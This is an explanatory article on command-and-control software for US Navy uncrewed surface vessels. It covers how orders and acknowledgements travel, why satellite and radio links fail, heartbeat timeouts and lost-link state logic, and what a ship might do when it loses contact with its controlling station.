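# Command-and-control software for autonomous warships: lost contact with crewed ships and the risk of unintended military action

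## What are autonomous warships, and what does their command-and-control software do?

An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is a ship or boat that operates with nobody aboard. Operators ashore or on another ship steer some of these vessels by remote control. Others steer themselves, using software that carries out orders roughly as a watch team on a bridge would. "Autonomous warship" is a loose name for the larger self-steering vessels, which navies plan to equip with sensors or missiles and send to sea for weeks alongside crewed ships. Operators use command-and-control (C2) software to give the vessels orders, see their reports and pass control from one station to another.

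USVs vary widely in size. In July 2026 American forces sent three Corsairs, small boats made by Saronic Technologies, against a maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. Military Times' *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026) describes this as the first American use of sea drones in combat. Seahawk, a US Navy prototype, is 42 metres long, displaces 145 tons and can stay at sea for months. A finding about an attack boat on a short mission may not hold for a ship like Seahawk. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* reported a similar point from Adm. Daryl Caudle, the Navy's senior officer, who said in October 2026 that uncrewed systems may have proved themselves in Ukraine but would have 5,000 nautical miles to cross in the Pacific.

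Navies want the larger vessels mainly to avoid the risk of keeping all their missiles on a few big warships. The US Navy plans to use large USVs as extra magazines and sensor platforms for its crewed ships, to avoid "putting too many eggs into one basket" (Congressional Research Service, *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)*, 2026). Leaving out bunks, galleys and other crew spaces can make each vessel cheaper. Commanders can also send a USV where they would hesitate to send sailors. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives this as one reason for a "hybrid fleet" of crewed and uncrewed ships in *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026).

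### One order, followed through the software

In July 2025 the Navy invited companies to propose designs for a vessel called the Modular Attack Surface Craft (MASC). It wanted each builder to supply autonomy software, perception systems and command and control (C2), along with the machinery and radios. Weapons were handled separately. Following a single order through these layers, such as an order to patrol a set area and report contacts, shows how they divide the work.

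If an officer on a destroyer gives the order, the destroyer is the control station, the place from which operators direct one or more uncrewed vessels. The officer draws the box on a chart in the C2 software, which turns the drawing into a message that specifies the corners of the box, start and finish times, a speed, areas to avoid, the types of contact to report, and whether the vessel may use its radar and radios. The Navy wanted MASC vessels to adjust their radio emissions according to instructions that arrive this way. It also wanted one station to run several vessels at once, so the C2 software has to track which vessel has which order.

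Aboard the USV, the vessel autonomy software turns the message into commands for the rudder and engines. It first plans a track that covers the box, such as parallel legs a few miles apart, then converts each leg into headings and speeds. Leidos (2026), the company behind Seahawk, says that vessel can also avoid collisions, go around restricted areas, switch to another communications path, and follow waypoints without GPS.

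The C2 software and the autonomy software must define "box" the same way. Suppose one treats the edge as a line the vessel must never cross, and the other treats it only as the limit of the search. A USV that dodges a tanker near the edge may then leave the box even though every component works as designed. Engineers settle such points in an interface control document, which defines the messages two components exchange and what each one means. The Navy asked for such documents for the interface between C2 and autonomy software on MASC.

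Perception software uses data from radar, cameras and other sensors to build a list of objects, each with a position, course, speed and type. Type affects steering because under COLREGS, the 1972 international rules for preventing collisions at sea, a ship under engine power must generally keep clear of one under sail or one with its fishing gear out. So when a trawler crosses the patrol line, the perception software labels it, and the autonomy software steers the vessel behind it and then back to its patrol leg. The label also goes to the destroyer in the contact report, which the officer sees as a symbol on a screen, perhaps with a picture. A wrong label can therefore lead to both a wrong manoeuvre and an inaccurate report.

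The order covers only patrolling and reporting, which involve no weapon, and nothing in the message should reach the software that controls one. On a vessel with missiles, weapon-control software takes in a target's position, prepares a missile and releases it on command. The Navy did not list this software among the things a MASC builder had to supply. Weapons would come aboard in shipping containers, as payloads that other Navy programmes might develop separately. One trade outlet thought these would almost certainly include the Mk 70, a container with four launch cells for missiles such as the Tomahawk. Leidos notes that an uncrewed vessel, the USV Ranger, test-fired an SM-6 missile from a modular launcher in 2021. But turning a "contact" into a "target" would mean passing data between products that may come from different suppliers, and the Navy's request to MASC builders did not cover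 how to do this.

A single order can already control a long voyage. In sea tests in 2026, candidate vessels for the Navy's newest programme had to cover more than 360 nautical miles in roughly 26 hours, an average of about 14 knots, on one input from a command-and-control (C2) station, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B*. This tested the software aboard much more than it tested C2, since the station had to send only one instruction.

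At other times people take the controls directly. A photograph by Plummer (2026) in *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel* shows a sailor operating Seahawk through a local remote-control system that April. The Navy calls the range in between "Delegated Autonomy Levels", which Caudle said would define what a crewed or uncrewed unit can do independently.

### Lost links, weapons and unintended action

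A lost link means that a vessel and its control station can no longer exchange messages reliably. A silent vessel has not necessarily lost its link. Military Times' *US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing* (2026) reported that the Navy wants its new medium vessels to be able to shut off all radio emissions on command and keep operating. To the destroyer's crew, a vessel ordered to keep quiet can look the same as one with a dead antenna. A vessel's lost-link behaviour is what it does once its software registers a lost link, and programmers have to fix this in advance. For MASC, the Navy wanted a vessel that could then safely continue its mission.

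Now suppose the USV in the box is armed, and one of its contacts looks like an enemy missile boat. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. A system with a human on the loop can engage without approval while a person watches and can stop it. In the simplest design, losing the link prevents the first system from firing because approval cannot reach it, but the second can still fire, and the person can no longer stop it.

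Two further terms, which the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons also uses, describe who picks the target. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, engages only targets that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself onto a ship is still semi-autonomous if an officer chose that ship. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and it still counts as autonomous if a supervisor can stop it.

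These terms describe weapons, and a ship can be autonomous without being an autonomous weapon. Sea Hunter, an older Navy prototype, travelled more than 2,000 nautical miles from Pearl Harbor to San Diego under its own software in 2026, according to Leidos. A ship could navigate that way with no weapon aboard, or with missiles that fire only at targets an officer elsewhere has picked.

An unintended engagement is a use of force against a person or object that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. In the patrol example, it would be a missile fired at the trawler because the perception software had labelled it a missile boat. "Unintended military action" also covers events that require no weapon, which even an unarmed surveillance vessel could cause. If the patrol box lies close to another country's territorial sea, a navigation error might carry the vessel across the line. The vessel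 might also hit the trawler, or turn to avoid traffic and end up heading straight for a foreign frigate, whose captain cannot tell whether a person ordered the turn. The Congressional Research Service lists miscalculation and escalation at sea among the questions Congress may want to raise about large USVs.

### From Sea Hunter to the medium-vessel marketplace

The American programme has changed its name and form several times. Its first vessel was Sea Hunter, which DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, developed to track submarines. The Navy ordered an improved version, Seahawk, in 2017 and received it in 2021, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Leidos kept the three-hulled design but redesigned the machinery to run for months without maintenance or a crew.

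Meanwhile, another Pentagon body, the Strategic Capabilities Office, ran a project called Ghost Fleet Overlord. The office invested about $370 million over three years and produced four larger vessels, including Ranger. The project ended in December 2021, and the Navy took over the ships and their control software.

The Navy planned to follow these prototypes with two classes, a Large USV and a Medium USV. It wanted to put missile launch cells on the large one, but Congress slowed that plan, partly over concerns about reliability. USNI News' *Navy to Expand Land-Based Testing for Unmanned Vessels* (2021) reported that lawmakers had seen no proof that the engines and electrical systems could run for weeks or months without people to tend them.

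In 2025 the Navy merged the two classes into MASC. Less than a year later, on 26 March 2026, it terminated the programme and opened a "marketplace" for medium vessels, in which companies become eligible for production orders if their nearly finished boats pass a test at sea. Rebecca Gassler, then head of the Navy's robotic systems portfolio, said MASC had been tailored to a specific mission and quantity, while the Navy now had a much wider variety of needs, according to Military Times' *US Navy launches new Golden Fleet-era USV program, terminates old one* (2026).

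So the marketplace replaces MASC and is not part of it, though the reuse of the "medium" label from the older programme can cause confusion. The marketplace's central requirement, a range of 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots with 25 tons on the payload deck, is the same as that of the main MASC design.

The Navy soon placed orders, buying 30 vessels in September 2026, ten each from Galliano Marine Services, Huntington Ingalls Industries and Saronic, at an average of $40 million apiece. Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (2026) reported that the first are due before the end of fiscal 2027. By the time of the orders, Gassler had lost her job after eight months in it. GAO, whose audit work ended in March 2025, had already blamed leadership turnover and shifting priorities for the Navy's limited success in turning prototypes into lasting programmes.

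Congress had legislated for MASC three months before the programme ended. Section 130 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, bars the Navy from contracting to build the first batch, "Block 0", until the Navy Secretary certifies that the vessels will be purpose-built to operate without human support systems or other requirements meant for crewed ships. The Navy's July 2025 request had listed living space for eight people for up to 14 days as a low priority. A ship with bunks can carry technicians who take the helm when the software malfunctions. A ship built to the section 130 standard has nobody aboard to do that, so any correction has to come over the communications link or from people who reach the vessel by boat or helicopter.

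Section 130 mentions only MASC Block 0, not any successor. Section 122 of the same act covers any programme for medium or large USVs. It bars the Navy from accepting vessels until their propulsion or electrical system has run for 720 hours (30 days) without maintenance or repair. Neither section sets a test for the software.

### The first deployment with a carrier

On 14 October 2026, acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao told an Army conference in Washington that the USS Theodore Roosevelt's carrier strike group was the first to deploy with a large uncrewed vessel. Shephard reported that the Navy had not identified the vessel or its payload.

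The uncrewed ship that deployed with the Roosevelt carrier strike group was almost certainly Seahawk. In January, Capt. Garrett Miller, a Navy commodore, said Seahawk would join a carrier strike group during the year (Fletcher, 2026, *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year*). Seahawk trained with the Roosevelt group in April, and Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship* named it before the group sailed. On 8 September, Leidos described Seahawk as the first vessel of its class to deploy operationally with a strike group. After Cao's speech, a person familiar with the ship confirmed the name to Bloomberg, whose report The Straits Times published as *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first*.

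Bloomberg reported that the group left San Diego in late September, while The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* gave the date as 8 October. Whether Seahawk is now armed matters more, and is also unclear. It was delivered unarmed in 2021, with surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. Cao told his audience to "imagine having more guns out there", but he may have meant this ship or only the ones he hopes will follow.

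The Navy is still working out how to use these vessels. In May 2026, the House Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defence bill proposed barring the Navy from taking delivery of USVs until it settles how to operate and employ them, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Looks To Restrict USV Deliveries Without Navy CONOPS And Strategy*.

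## How do orders reach an uncrewed ship, and where can the connection fail?

Once the officer on the destroyer has drawn the patrol box, the C2 software gives the order a number and a time and passes it to a gateway, a computer that translates between networks with different formats. From there the order goes to the uncrewed vessel by direct radio or satellite.

Most direct radio links are line-of-sight links, which work only while neither antenna is below the other's horizon. Their range depends on antenna height. The range is about 20 nautical miles between an antenna 30 metres above the water on the destroyer and one at 12 metres on the USV. An aircraft relaying the signal from 3,000 metres could reach the same USV from about 130 nautical miles away. High-frequency radio can go much further by bouncing signals off the upper atmosphere, but it carries little data.

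At longer range, the order usually goes by satellite. On a commercial service such as SpaceX's Starlink, it typically travels from a terminal on the destroyer up to a satellite, down to a ground station, through the company's network, and back up to a satellite within range of the USV. A fault at any of these steps can stop the order, and the Navy controls only the terminals at either end.

Aboard the USV, a computer checks that the message came from an authorised station and converts it into commands for the vessel autonomy software. The USV then sends back an acknowledgement. This may come from the radio and confirm only that the message arrived intact, or it may come from the autonomy software and confirm that it has accepted, started or finished the order. An officer who reads "received" as "accepted" may think the vessel is on patrol when its software has rejected the order, perhaps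 because one corner of the patrol box lies in a restricted area.

If no acknowledgement comes, the officer cannot tell whether the order or the reply was lost. The officer can resend the order, but the USV may then receive it twice. Repeating "steer 270 degrees" does no harm, but repeating "turn 20 degrees to port" puts the ship on the wrong heading. Numbering each order lets the onboard software discard duplicates, and adding an expiry time lets it discard an order that arrives an hour late, after the officer has changed the plan.

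### The Navy's common interfaces

The Navy used to connect each new vessel to its control station with purpose-built software. According to Wilhelm (2023), in *PEO USC Science and Technology Directorate Portfolio and UMAA Overview*, engineers developed a separate solution for each combination of vehicle, mission, payload and C2 system. Three types of vessel, four payloads and two C2 systems make 24 combinations for a single mission. With a common standard, engineers would have to adapt only the nine products, once each. The Navy now faces this problem of multiplying combinations because three makers are building its new medium vessels.

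The Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA) is a set of government-owned interface definitions for the software aboard uncrewed surface and underwater vessels. Its interface control documents group related messages, such as those for manoeuvring, engineering or awareness of nearby traffic. The messages travel over a shared "bus" that uses an open standard, the Data Distribution Service (DDS). A component publishes messages on a named topic, and any component that needs them subscribes. For example, the autonomy software can publish a rudder command and the steering system can receive it, without either maker knowing how the other's product works inside.

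Under UMAA, a component that receives a command acts on it and acknowledges it by publishing its status for others to read, according to RTI, a company that sells DDS software. UMAA 6.0 defines about 600 types of data but, with one exception, leaves out the DDS settings that govern delivery. These settings determine whether the software resends a lost message, how long a message stays valid, and whether a component that has just restarted receives the last message again. If the steering system requires guaranteed delivery and the autonomy software offers only best-effort delivery, DDS will not connect them. With a different mismatch, a computer that reboots mid-voyage could receive a rudder command from before the reboot and treat it as new.

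So two products can use UMAA's definitions correctly and still fail to work together. According to Wilhelm's slides, UMAA is "NOT 'plug and play'" and full interoperability takes further engineering. UMAA also doesn't supply working software, apart from examples.

UMAA covers only what happens aboard the vessel and how vessels cooperate with each other. A separate project, the Common Control System, covers the operator's side. In its fiscal 2020 budget papers, the U.S. Navy described this system as control software for use on ships, on shore and in aircraft, with one part for controlling the vehicle and another for planning its mission. The two projects draw on the same underlying data model, so a term such as "patrol box" should be less likely to have different definitions at the control station and on the vessel. Engineers still have to check what each piece of software does with the term.

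The Common Control System was supposed to be compulsory. Vice Adm. James Kilby, then in charge of the Navy's warfighting requirements, said that any programme that could not or would not use it had to seek a waiver, according to USNI News' *Navy Developing Unmanned Systems Network Key to New Campaign Plan* (2020). Capt. Pete Small, who managed the Navy's uncrewed maritime programmes, had explained the reasoning at a conference covered by DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service. He said that a different interface for each vehicle burdens the sailors who have to learn them all and makes operations centres harder to put together.

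The Navy kept more than one command-and-control system. Capt. Jonathan Williams, an officer in charge of technology at its Fourth Fleet, later said the Navy had more of these platforms than it needed, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Should Consolidate Command-And-Control Platforms For Unmanned Vessels, Official Says*.

Different suppliers' systems can exchange data, at least in one direction. At the 2026 Lanternfish exercise, a sonar made by Ultra Maritime detected underwater drones and passed their tracks to Lattice, the defence company Anduril's battle-management software. Lattice forwarded them to the Navy's own control system, cUxV, and an operator in the Navy's Unmanned Operations Center saw them seconds later. Anduril also said in its press release, carried by Naval News as *Ultra Maritime, Anduril Track UUV Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise*, that neither side had to write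 custom software. But these were reports travelling to an operator. Sending an order to a moving ship and getting a reliable acknowledgement back is harder, and Anduril did not describe testing it.

### Joining Link 16

Crewed warships already use Link 16, a military data network for American and allied forces, to share what they detect. When one ship reports a contact, the others see it on their displays. Link 16 radios need a line of sight to each other, so the services use gateways to forward messages over longer-range networks.

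Defense News reported in December 2025 that small autonomous boats made by HavocAI would join Link 16 through one such gateway, the joint range extension from the contractor SAIC. HavocAI's chief executive, Paul Lwin, said the boats could work as weapon systems "right away", but the companies mostly described the boats sending surveillance data back to command centres. A vessel can report over Link 16 without taking orders through it, and it is unclear from the companies' announcement whether anyone would command the boats that way.

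Similarly, NATO's Task Force X Baltic, which began in June 2025, fed data from uncrewed vessels into an analysis tool at the alliance's maritime headquarters, according to Janes' *STANAG 4817 completes NATO's MUS jigsaw* (2025).

Connecting a vessel to Link 16 does not necessarily give it a second way to communicate. HavocAI's boats use Starlink. If they also reach the Link 16 gateway through Starlink, an outage cuts them off from Link 16 too, even if the gateway and every warship on the network are working normally.

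### Why contact fails

A jammer drowns out a signal by transmitting on the frequencies the receiver uses. Because jamming acts on receivers, it may block only one direction of a link. A jammer near the USV and far from the destroyer can stop orders from getting through while the destroyer still receives the USV's position reports. The link looks normal on the officer's screen until the USV fails to respond to a new order.

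A USV ordered to keep radio silence turns off its transmitters but can still receive. The destroyer can send it a new order but will get no acknowledgement. The onboard software should therefore not treat the absence of its own transmissions as a lost link. The destroyer's crew can also set in advance when the silence will end, so they have reason to suspect a fault if the USV is still silent after that time.

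Distance matters most when satellites are unavailable. A USV scouting 100 nautical miles ahead of the carrier is far beyond direct radio range, so an aircraft or another vessel would have to relay the signal. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, told Breaking Defense that the Navy would use Seahawk's deployment to learn how reliably it can communicate with the vessel and whether to keep the vessel close or operate it over the horizon. The Navy lists communication relays among the payloads its medium vessels could carry in containers. A USV carrying a relay could extend the communication range of others, but losing it would cut off every vessel that depended on it.

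An intruder can cause a lost link by blocking messages. An intruder can also leave the connection working and alter messages or insert false ones, which is harder to deal with because messages keep arriving and the USV's lost-link behaviour never starts. Encryption and authentication protect messages between the control station and the vessel, but they offer little protection if the intruder is already inside the station's software. A false order sent from there would carry valid credentials, and having a second radio would not stop it.

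### The Starlink disruptions of 2025

The best-documented failures involved the satellite service Starlink and became public through internal Navy documents that Reuters obtained. In August 2025, a worldwide Starlink outage interrupted a Navy test of uncrewed boats off California. About two dozen boats drifted without communications and operations stopped for almost an hour, according to MarineLink's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), which republished the Reuters report. The officials running the test realised that they had a single point of failure.

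Reuters gave only the month of the outage, but it was probably the one on 18 August. *Starlink users around the world report connectivity problems* (Combs, 2025) described that outage as the second significant one in less than a month.

The Navy had already seen problems with Starlink before the August outage. In April 2025, it ran a series of tests in California with uncrewed boats and flying drones. A Navy safety report found that Starlink had struggled to provide a solid connection because controlling several systems at once used so much data. The report also identified problems with radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat. In the weeks before the outage, intermittent Starlink connections disrupted another series of tests. The causes of those connection losses were not immediately clear.

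When a network is overloaded rather than down, messages may still get through, but late, and an operator steering from a video feed may be reacting to where the boat was several seconds earlier. Video takes up far more capacity than orders do. If each of 24 boats sends video at 5 megabits per second, the network has to carry 120 megabits per second, while a patrol order might need only a few kilobytes. Giving orders priority over video would help with congestion, but it would not have helped in August, when there was no connection at all.

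These tests involved small craft that looked like speedboats without seats, including models made by BlackSea and Saronic. A ship like Seahawk, which can follow a long route after a single instruction, needs much less data to stay on course, so an hour without Starlink would not necessarily leave it adrift. But unless another link was working, it could not report contacts or receive new orders, which could matter more on an armed ship than on an unarmed test boat.

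The Pentagon did not answer Reuters' questions about the drone test. Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer, replied only in general terms that the department's network draws on several robust and resilient systems. She did not say whether the boats off California had a backup link or, if they did, why it did not keep them running. The Navy and SpaceX did not respond to requests for comment.

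Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, thinks the Navy should accept the risk because Starlink is cheap, commercially available and reaches almost everywhere. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, says that without Starlink the US government would have no access to a global network of satellites in low orbit. These are good reasons to use Starlink, but not to rely on it alone.

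Starlink has close to 10,000 satellites, so losing a few would do little harm, but they all depend on the same software on the ground. On 24 July 2025, less than a month before the August outage, a fault in that software took down the whole service for about two and a half hours. The Kyiv Independent's *Global Starlink outage affects Ukrainian soldiers on the frontlines* quoted a Starlink vice president, Michael Nicolls, who blamed the failure of "key internal software services that operate the core network".

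Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote during a global Starlink outage that the service was down along the entire front. The Independent's *Ukraine says Starlink's huge global outage hit military communications* (2025) noted that Starlink had resisted jamming through three and a half years of war. A link that is very hard for an enemy to disrupt can therefore still fail because of a fault at the company that runs it.

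The company can also cut the service on purpose, which looks the same from the vessel as a technical failure. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, ordered Starlink coverage cut in parts of Ukraine during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in 2022, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*.

### What a second link is worth

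The usual remedy for an unreliable link is to add another one. Suppose an uncrewed ship has a satellite link and a separate radio link, each working 99% of the time. Either one alone would be down for about 88 hours a year. If the links fail independently, both would be down 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01), leaving the ship without contact for about 53 minutes a year.

Now suppose both links also depend on one component, such as a power supply or a gateway, and that this component is faulty 0.1% of the time. While it is faulty, neither link works. That adds 0.001 × 8,760 hours, or nearly nine hours a year, and accounts for about nine-tenths of the total time without contact. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Adding a third link, as good as the other two, hardly helps:

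| Links aboard | Time without contact in a year |
|---|---|
| One link, up 99% of the time | about 88 hours |
| Two independent links | about 53 minutes |
| Two links plus a shared fault, present 0.1% of the time | about 9 hours 38 minutes |
| Three links plus the same shared fault | about 8 hours 46 minutes |

The figures are invented, but they show where to look for improvements. Once a vessel has two decent links, its designers will usually gain more by finding and removing shared dependencies than by buying another radio. These dependencies may be hard to spot. Two satellite services from different companies might use the same ground station, or both terminals might get their time signal from the same GPS receiver.

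Annual averages can also mislead. The July and August outages of 2025 together lasted about three and a half hours. A service with no other faults that year would have been up 99.96% of the time, much better than either link in the example. Yet the August outage stopped about two dozen boats at once. When a fleet shares one service, a single outage can affect many vessels at the same time, so a figure for one vessel is a poor measure of the risk to the group.

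The assumption that the links fail independently is even weaker in war. An enemy who wants to isolate a USV will try to jam its radio and disrupt its satellite link at the same time, when the vessel's reports matter most. Even good peacetime records of each link are not enough to estimate how likely this is.

### If the controlling ship is lost

The Navy intends to rely on crewed ships to control uncrewed ones in the worst conditions. *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (Gassler and Trinque, 2026), written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, states that crewed platforms "will assure command and control" of uncrewed systems "under the most challenging combat conditions", but does not explain how. The most likely method is to keep a crewed ship close enough to use direct radio when satellites fail. In the earlier example, that is within about 20 nautical miles, unless an aircraft is available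 to relay the signal.

This removes the dependence on a satellite company, but if the crewed ship sank, every vessel it controls would lose the ship's radios, satellite terminals and operators at once. The danger grows with the number of vessels each station runs. The Navy wants that number to rise, and NIWC Atlantic, one of its engineering centres, has worked with the Portuguese Navy on trials in which a single operator manages air, surface and underwater vehicles. An enemy is also most likely to attack the crewed ship when the Navy would most need it, and transmitting orders by radio makes the ship easier to find.

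Shephard raised the same question about the Roosevelt deployment, asking what happens to uncrewed vessels if the ship controlling them is lost. Kilby's 2020 plan suggests that another station could take over. He wanted an aircraft to be able to control a surface vessel and then pass it to a crewed ship or an operations centre ashore. The handover needs a working link to the new station, and if that station is ashore and the USV is far out in the Pacific, the link will probably run through a satellite. If an enemy has already disrupted the satellites, sinking the destroyer could leave the USV with only the instructions already aboard.

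## What is the ship supposed to do when it loses contact?

The Navy gave its clearest public answer in its July 2025 request for MASC designs, where it wrote that a vessel "should be able to safely continue the mission" if it loses communications with its control station. "Safely" probably refers to navigation, because the sentence appears under the heading of autonomous manoeuvre, between requests that the vessel avoid collisions and follow COLREGS. The text, which the Congressional Research Service reprinted, contains no rule for weapons aboard a vessel that has lost contact.

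The Navy did not firmly require ships to continue the mission either. It set minimums for payload, range and speed, but listed this ability among its "highly desired" attributes. TWZ's *Navy’s Drone Ship Plans Get Shaken Up Again* reports that the later marketplace kept many of MASC's minimums with little or no change. The ability to continue the mission was never one of those minimums, so the Navy may have dropped it.

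### Heartbeats and timeouts

Software aboard a ship can detect a failed link only from the absence of messages, but messages would also stop arriving if the control station had nothing to send. The station therefore sends a short "heartbeat" message at regular intervals, even when it has no orders. Each heartbeat restarts a timer on the ship. If the timer reaches a set limit, called the timeout, the software registers a lost link.

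According to MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*, part of a messaging standard used mainly on small drones, a system on a radio link typically sends one heartbeat message a second and is considered disconnected after four or five are missed. The standard does not fix these numbers, because the right choice depends on the channel.

Suppose a ship expects one heartbeat per second and the link loses 10% of them at random. The chance that five particular heartbeats in a row go missing is 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000. With 86,400 heartbeats a day, a run of at least five misses will start about 0.8 times a day on average, so a ship with a five-second timeout would register a lost link almost daily with nothing wrong. The chance of ten misses in a row is one in 10 billion, so a ten-second timeout would run out by chance about once in 350 years.

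The example treats each lost heartbeat as independent of the one before, which is why doubling the timeout seems to solve the problem. Real losses come in bursts, because a jammer, or a wave that tilts the antenna away from a satellite, blocks many heartbeats in succession. Suppose the link still loses 10% of heartbeats overall, but in bursts that last 20 seconds on average, with perfect reception in between. That makes 432 bursts a day. If a burst has the same chance of ending in each second, about 270 of them will outlast a ten-second timeout.

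| Timeout | Distance covered at 25 knots | How often it runs out: random losses | How often it runs out: losses in bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | about 64 metres | about 0.8 times a day | about 350 times a day |
| 10 seconds | about 130 metres | once in 350 years | about 270 times a day |
| 60 seconds | about 770 metres | practically never | about 21 times a day |
| 5 minutes | about 3.9 kilometres | practically never | once in about 29 years |

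An average dropout rate can mislead because it doesn't show how long each dropout lasts. Breaking Defense (2011) reported that a Pentagon tester had counted missions by Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter, as incomplete if the data link dropped out. The admiral responsible for the helicopter objected to applying this to a five-minute dropout in a five-hour mission. Five minutes is only 1.7% of five hours, but at one heartbeat per second it is 300 consecutive misses. If 1.7% of heartbeats went missing at random, even five consecutive misses would occur only about once in 25 years. Whether a five-minute dropout should count as a failure depends on what the aircraft does during that time.

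A longer timeout means fewer false alarms, but the ship travels further before the software reacts. At 25 knots it covers about 770 metres in 60 seconds. This hardly matters if the ship is following a patrol track that an officer has approved. But if an operator was steering it remotely, the ship may spend that minute holding its last rudder order with nobody watching where it goes. A timeout of a second or two makes sense for remote steering, while several minutes may be fine for a ship that steers itself.

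The timer also fails if the wrong signal restarts it. On a forum for ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, a user called Corrado described a drone whose onboard companion computer sent its own heartbeats to the flight controller. These would have kept the lost-link routine from starting even when the radio link to the ground was down. Corrado turned off the companion computer's heartbeats so that the flight controller received only those from the ground station. A ship in contact with two stations could have a similar fault if heartbeats from a station that is only monitoring it keep restarting the timer after the ship loses contact with the station in command.

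Heartbeats can also continue after the program that gives the orders has frozen, if a separate process sends them. MAVSDK, a programming toolkit for MAVLink drones, guards against this with its *Heartbeat Watchdog* feature, which stops the heartbeats if that program stops sending regular signals.

### Connected, degraded, lost, recovering

Programmers often write lost-link logic as a state machine, in which the software is always in one of a few named states and only specified events can move it to another. A simple version for the patrolling USV might have four states, with timings invented for illustration.

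In the connected state, the ship accepts orders and sends reports. After five missed heartbeats, it enters the degraded state, in which it continues its patrol, tries its other radio, stops sending video to free capacity and ends any direct steering by an operator. These steps cause little disruption, so a false alarm does no harm, and the ship returns to the connected state once heartbeats arrive steadily. After 60 seconds without a heartbeat, the ship enters the lost state and starts the lost-link behaviour, which might take it off its patrol. Having two timeouts lets the software respond quickly to a possible loss of contact but wait longer before taking steps that would be more disruptive if the alarm were false.

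When a heartbeat arrives after a loss of contact, the ship should enter a recovering state before it returns to the connected state. In the recovering state, the software identifies the station, reports what the ship has done since contact failed, discards expired orders and waits for the operator to confirm or replace the current order. The lost-link behaviour continues until the operator does so.

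The software also needs a test of whether the link is steady enough to trust. Without one, a ship on a poor link could turn for home and back again every few minutes. Requiring 30 heartbeats in a row is too strict, because a link with 10% random loss would take almost four minutes on average to deliver them. The same link will usually pass a test that requires 25 of the last 30 heartbeats.

Heartbeats from the station show only that its messages are reaching the ship. The drone project NGCP adds a second message from the station, indicating whether the vehicle's reports are arriving. The vehicle can then distinguish a healthy link from an unstable one on which it receives messages but its reports don't get through.

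A destroyer hiding from an enemy may need to stop sending heartbeats, because the enemy can home in on a radio message sent every second. The officer can first tell the USV when the heartbeats will resume, and the software can suspend its timer until then. But if the destroyer sinks during the silence, the USV will not register a lost link until that time has passed.

### Fire Scout, 2010

On 2 August 2010, operators at Patuxent River in Maryland lost contact with a Fire Scout helicopter about 75 minutes after take-off. Its lost-link routine should have flown it back to base, but it flew about 20 nautical miles the wrong way, into restricted airspace near Washington. The Navy attributed the failure to a "software anomaly that allowed the aircraft not to follow its preprogrammed flight procedures" (FlightGlobal, 2010).

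The operators regained control by switching to another ground station. They had been out of contact for about 20 minutes, and the helicopter was about 40 miles from Washington, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. By then the North American air defence command was about to launch F-16 fighters. SpaceWar reported that an admiral said commanders had reviewed their options but were "not close" to shooting the helicopter down.

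The Navy's statement does not explain what the anomaly was. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), drawing on reporting by Aviation Week, says that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, and this made it abandon the routine. If so, the software counted the link as restored after a single message. A recovering state guards against this error because one message cannot cancel the lost-link behaviour.

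Faults that depend on timing are hard to find by testing. A programmer can check that the routine starts when the link fails and that the vehicle obeys commands when the link works, but still miss what happens when a command arrives during the switch from one to the other. Fire Scouts had flown about 1,000 hours by then, and a Navy spokesman said nothing similar had happened before. A ship operating continuously at sea would reach 1,000 hours in about six weeks.

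A ship travelling at 25 knots would have covered only about eight nautical miles in those 20 minutes. But the helicopter was transmitting a code to tell air traffic controllers it had lost contact, according to The Register, and a ship under orders to keep radio silence would not give that warning.

### Stop, circle, return or continue

When the software detects a lost link, the ship can stop, circle, head for a rendezvous, continue its mission or accept another controller, and each option creates its own danger.

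Stopping is the simplest response and suits small boats on a test range. The operators know roughly where to look at first, but a one-knot current will carry a stopped ship 12 nautical miles in half a day, perhaps into a shipping lane or another country's waters. An enemy can also board it easily. Under COLREGS, a drifting ship with working engines still counts as under way and must keep clear of others when the rules require it. The autonomy software must therefore be ready to get the ship moving again.

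Uncrewed aircraft normally circle when they lose contact. A ship that circles, or loiters, keeps enough speed to steer and stays in an area its commander has judged safe. But it also stays where the link failed, so if a jammer is the cause, the ship could circle within the jammer's range until its fuel runs low.

Heading for a rendezvous gives the ship a better chance of restoring contact, since the meeting point can be close to the destroyer. But the destroyer will keep moving, and at 20 knots it covers 120 nautical miles in six hours, so the ship needs a timetable of meeting points. An enemy who follows the ship may find the destroyer. A fixed rule to leave the patrol area also lets an enemy make the ship abandon its post by jamming the link.

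Continuing the mission avoids this, which is probably why the Navy asked for it. The sailing itself seems feasible, since the 2026 sea tests required long voyages on a single order. ExecutiveBiz (2026) reports that Leidos has also tested LAVA, Seahawk's autonomy software, on ten ships.

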